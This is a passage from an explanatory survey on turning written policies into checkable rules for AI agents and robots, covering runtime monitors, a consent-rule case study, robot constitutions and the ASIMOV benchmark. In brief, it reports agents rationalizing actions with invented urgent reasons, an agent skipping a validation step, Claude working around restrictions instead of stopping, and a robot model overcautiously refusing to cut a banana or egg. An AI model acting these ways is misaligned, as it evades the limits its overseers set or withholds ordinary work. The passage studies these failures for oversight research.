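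Three language-model agents produce the translation. The first, the translator, writes the rules, and the second invents sample runs from the manual and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then checks whether the rules classify the runs the same way. For each disagreement, the translator must either correct the rules or argue from the manual that the label is wrong. The third agent coordinates the process and settles disputes. Anand and colleagues accept that agreement between rules and labels is evidence of a good translation, not proof, since two agents could, for instance, misread a sentence in the same way and agree on the wrong rule.

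During a task, the system blocks any call that breaks a rule or would make a violation unavoidable later. It also tells the agent which rule applies and what to do next. Without this advice, agents tended to keep repeating blocked calls.

The main measure is strict, because an agent passes a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. These results are for the version that gives its advice as text:

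| Agent | Tasks | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | airline | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 | healthcare | 87% | 92% |

The three-point gain in retail is well within the margin of error, while the gain for Llama 3.1 is very large. The first four rows come from MANTRA, a benchmark that the same four researchers built. The last two come from AgentOrca, which other researchers built, so the improvement doesn't depend on the team's own tests. The team kept a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of the main results because its grading program ignored the arguments of tool calls and accepted some incorrect runs.

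An agent can fail a task by breaking a rule or only by not finishing, and these are very different failures when the rule is meant to prevent harm. Anand and colleagues assess the translation by its effect on scores for compliance and task completion. They used Claude Opus 5 as the translator, and compliance dropped when weaker models translated the rules.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, translate the documentation that comes with "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. One of their examples is software that finds moving objects in video from a car. The agent first estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The rule is that another skill may not use such an intermediate result until something has validated it:

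□(needs validation(x) ∧ use(x) → earlier validated(x))

In one recorded run, the agent skipped this step. The final output later passed the agent's format check, but it relied on an unchecked estimate. Any mistake in that estimate could have led a car to treat a pedestrian as background.

On 152 labelled runs, the system caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. These figures cover the whole process, from the English documentation to the verdict. In 216 further runs with real skills, it found 34 confirmed violations, one of which led to the discovery of a flaw in NVIDIA's instructions that the maintainer acknowledged. The system can detect only what appears as a tool call, so it would miss files deleted inside a script.

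Most of these systems translate their rules once and reuse them, but the in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) translates its policy at the start of every conversation, which lets it match the rules to the tools available at the time. In one example, the resulting program looks up the position of every window and creates an obligation concerning each window whose value is above 20. The program applies each rule the same way throughout a conversation, but the translation may differ in the next one.

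### A case study with duties

The agent systems above use temporal logic without operators for duty. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, combine the two in a case study from July. They are developing software that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data, such as the increased spending that can accompany a manic episode. They wrote its rules by hand, drawing on their own ethics review, earlier research and the EU AI Act. One rule forbids the system to collect or use data without valid consent:

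F((Collect(S, f, p, t) ∨ UseData(S, p, t)) ∧ ¬ConsentValid(p, t))

F means "it is forbidden that", S is the system, f is a type of data, p is a participant and t is a time.

Adedeji and colleagues first used Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether all the rules could be true together. They could, but in the case Z3 found, the system collected no data, used no data and recorded no withdrawals. The researchers therefore described a violation of each rule and checked whether it was possible. Z3 found that none was. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a badly translated rule contradicts a description of its own violation. A more useful test confirmed that the system may still collect data when it meets all the conditions.

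Two of the formulas have consequences that their authors probably didn't want. The withdrawal rule makes a person's consent invalid at every later time, so someone who leaves the study can never validly consent again, even if she changes her mind. The other formula requires that if a system is responsible, it is fair, mitigates bias and doesn't discriminate. A system that isn't responsible can therefore discriminate without breaking this rule.

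Before running the solver, Adedeji and colleagues turned the duties into ordinary constraints. Like a planner's limits, these can't express what should happen after a violation, such as deleting data that the system collected without consent. The predicates also need tests for when they apply, as Injurious did. Consent is valid only if the participant has the capacity to decide, is adequately informed and acts voluntarily. Adedeji and colleagues acknowledge that assessing capacity may require a clinician.

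### Constitutions for robots

Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, left the rules in English. They placed a set of rules, which they call a constitution, before each question to a model. They generated most of their constitutions automatically. Given a photograph of an ordinary room, a model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator drew it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that room, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One of these rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

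The same process produced questions for their ASIMOV benchmark. Other questions came from hospital reports of injuries and from dilemmas, including some in science fiction. In one case, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is how often the model agrees with people.

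Each model also took the test after being told that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. This gives some idea of how much the written rules contribute by themselves. The scores are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

| Constitution | Normal | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws with ten rounds of amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
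| 128 generated rules with ten rounds of amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal use, even the best of these constitutions added only about four points, so the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. The comparison isn't exact, since a model without a constitution answers a vaguer question. When the model's values were reversed, the long constitution worked much better than the Three Laws. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" leaves little to interpret, whereas a model has to use its own idea of harm to apply the First Law. But the long constitution has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review constitutions before using them, and few people will carefully review one that long.

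The amendments come from a model that looks for cases where a rule gives a bad result. For the First Law, one case was a robot that refuses to perform lifesaving surgery because cutting the patient would injure her. The amended law lets the robot operate if that minimizes harm. This is sensible for surgery, but the amendments lowered the score of the Three Laws. They greatly improved the scores of some other constitutions, including one with 32 rules whose average across the two tests rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds.

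In a live demonstration, the model correctly rejected using a knife on someone's hand. But it also rejected cutting a banana, because one of its rules protected fragile items, and cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana judgment a failure of common sense but regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

Later versions of the benchmark are closer to what a working robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and physical limits. For example, a model learns that each of the robot's arms can carry 10 kg and has to point to the objects it may lift. Models tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text. ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes its four parts, which test whether a model in charge of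 a robot:

- refuses tasks that break the robot's operating limits;
- stops the robot if the hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- holds back tasks that the robot probably can't perform;
- asks for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear.

Hansen and Xu report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that the new model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone approached and restarted it once the area was clear. In the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation.

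### Exact rules or judgment?

Sermanet and colleagues conclude that any constitution needs common sense to interpret it. OpenAI makes a similar case in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revision organizes the guidance around five values, including harm minimization. It also keeps some fixed points, including firm safety boundaries and a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

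The backup rule shows why judgment is attractive. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete 500 test files that the agent created an hour ago. Our finished rule makes it copy all 500 to tape first, while a sensible assistant would just delete them. The designer could add an exception for temporary files, but she would have to define "temporary", and somebody will eventually keep the only copy of a paper in a temporary folder.

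The drawback of relying on judgment is that nobody can check it in advance the way a program checks a formula. OpenAI's Model Spec teaches judgment partly through examples, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters.

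An exact rule gives the same verdict on the same trace every time. On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues' automata were competitive in accuracy with language-model judges and checked each call orders of magnitude faster. Exact rules also leave an agent less room to rationalize its actions, as the travel agents did by inventing urgent reasons. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

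Language models are good at judging single facts but less dependable about sequences of events, so a model can interpret each event while a program keeps track of the order. Anand and colleagues' system already does this. A separate language model reads the user's request and records whether it gives an urgent reason, and the formal rules then use that record. What counts as "urgent" still depends on that model. If it accepts "my boss hates economy" as an urgent reason and no economy seats are left, the agent can book business class without violating any formula.
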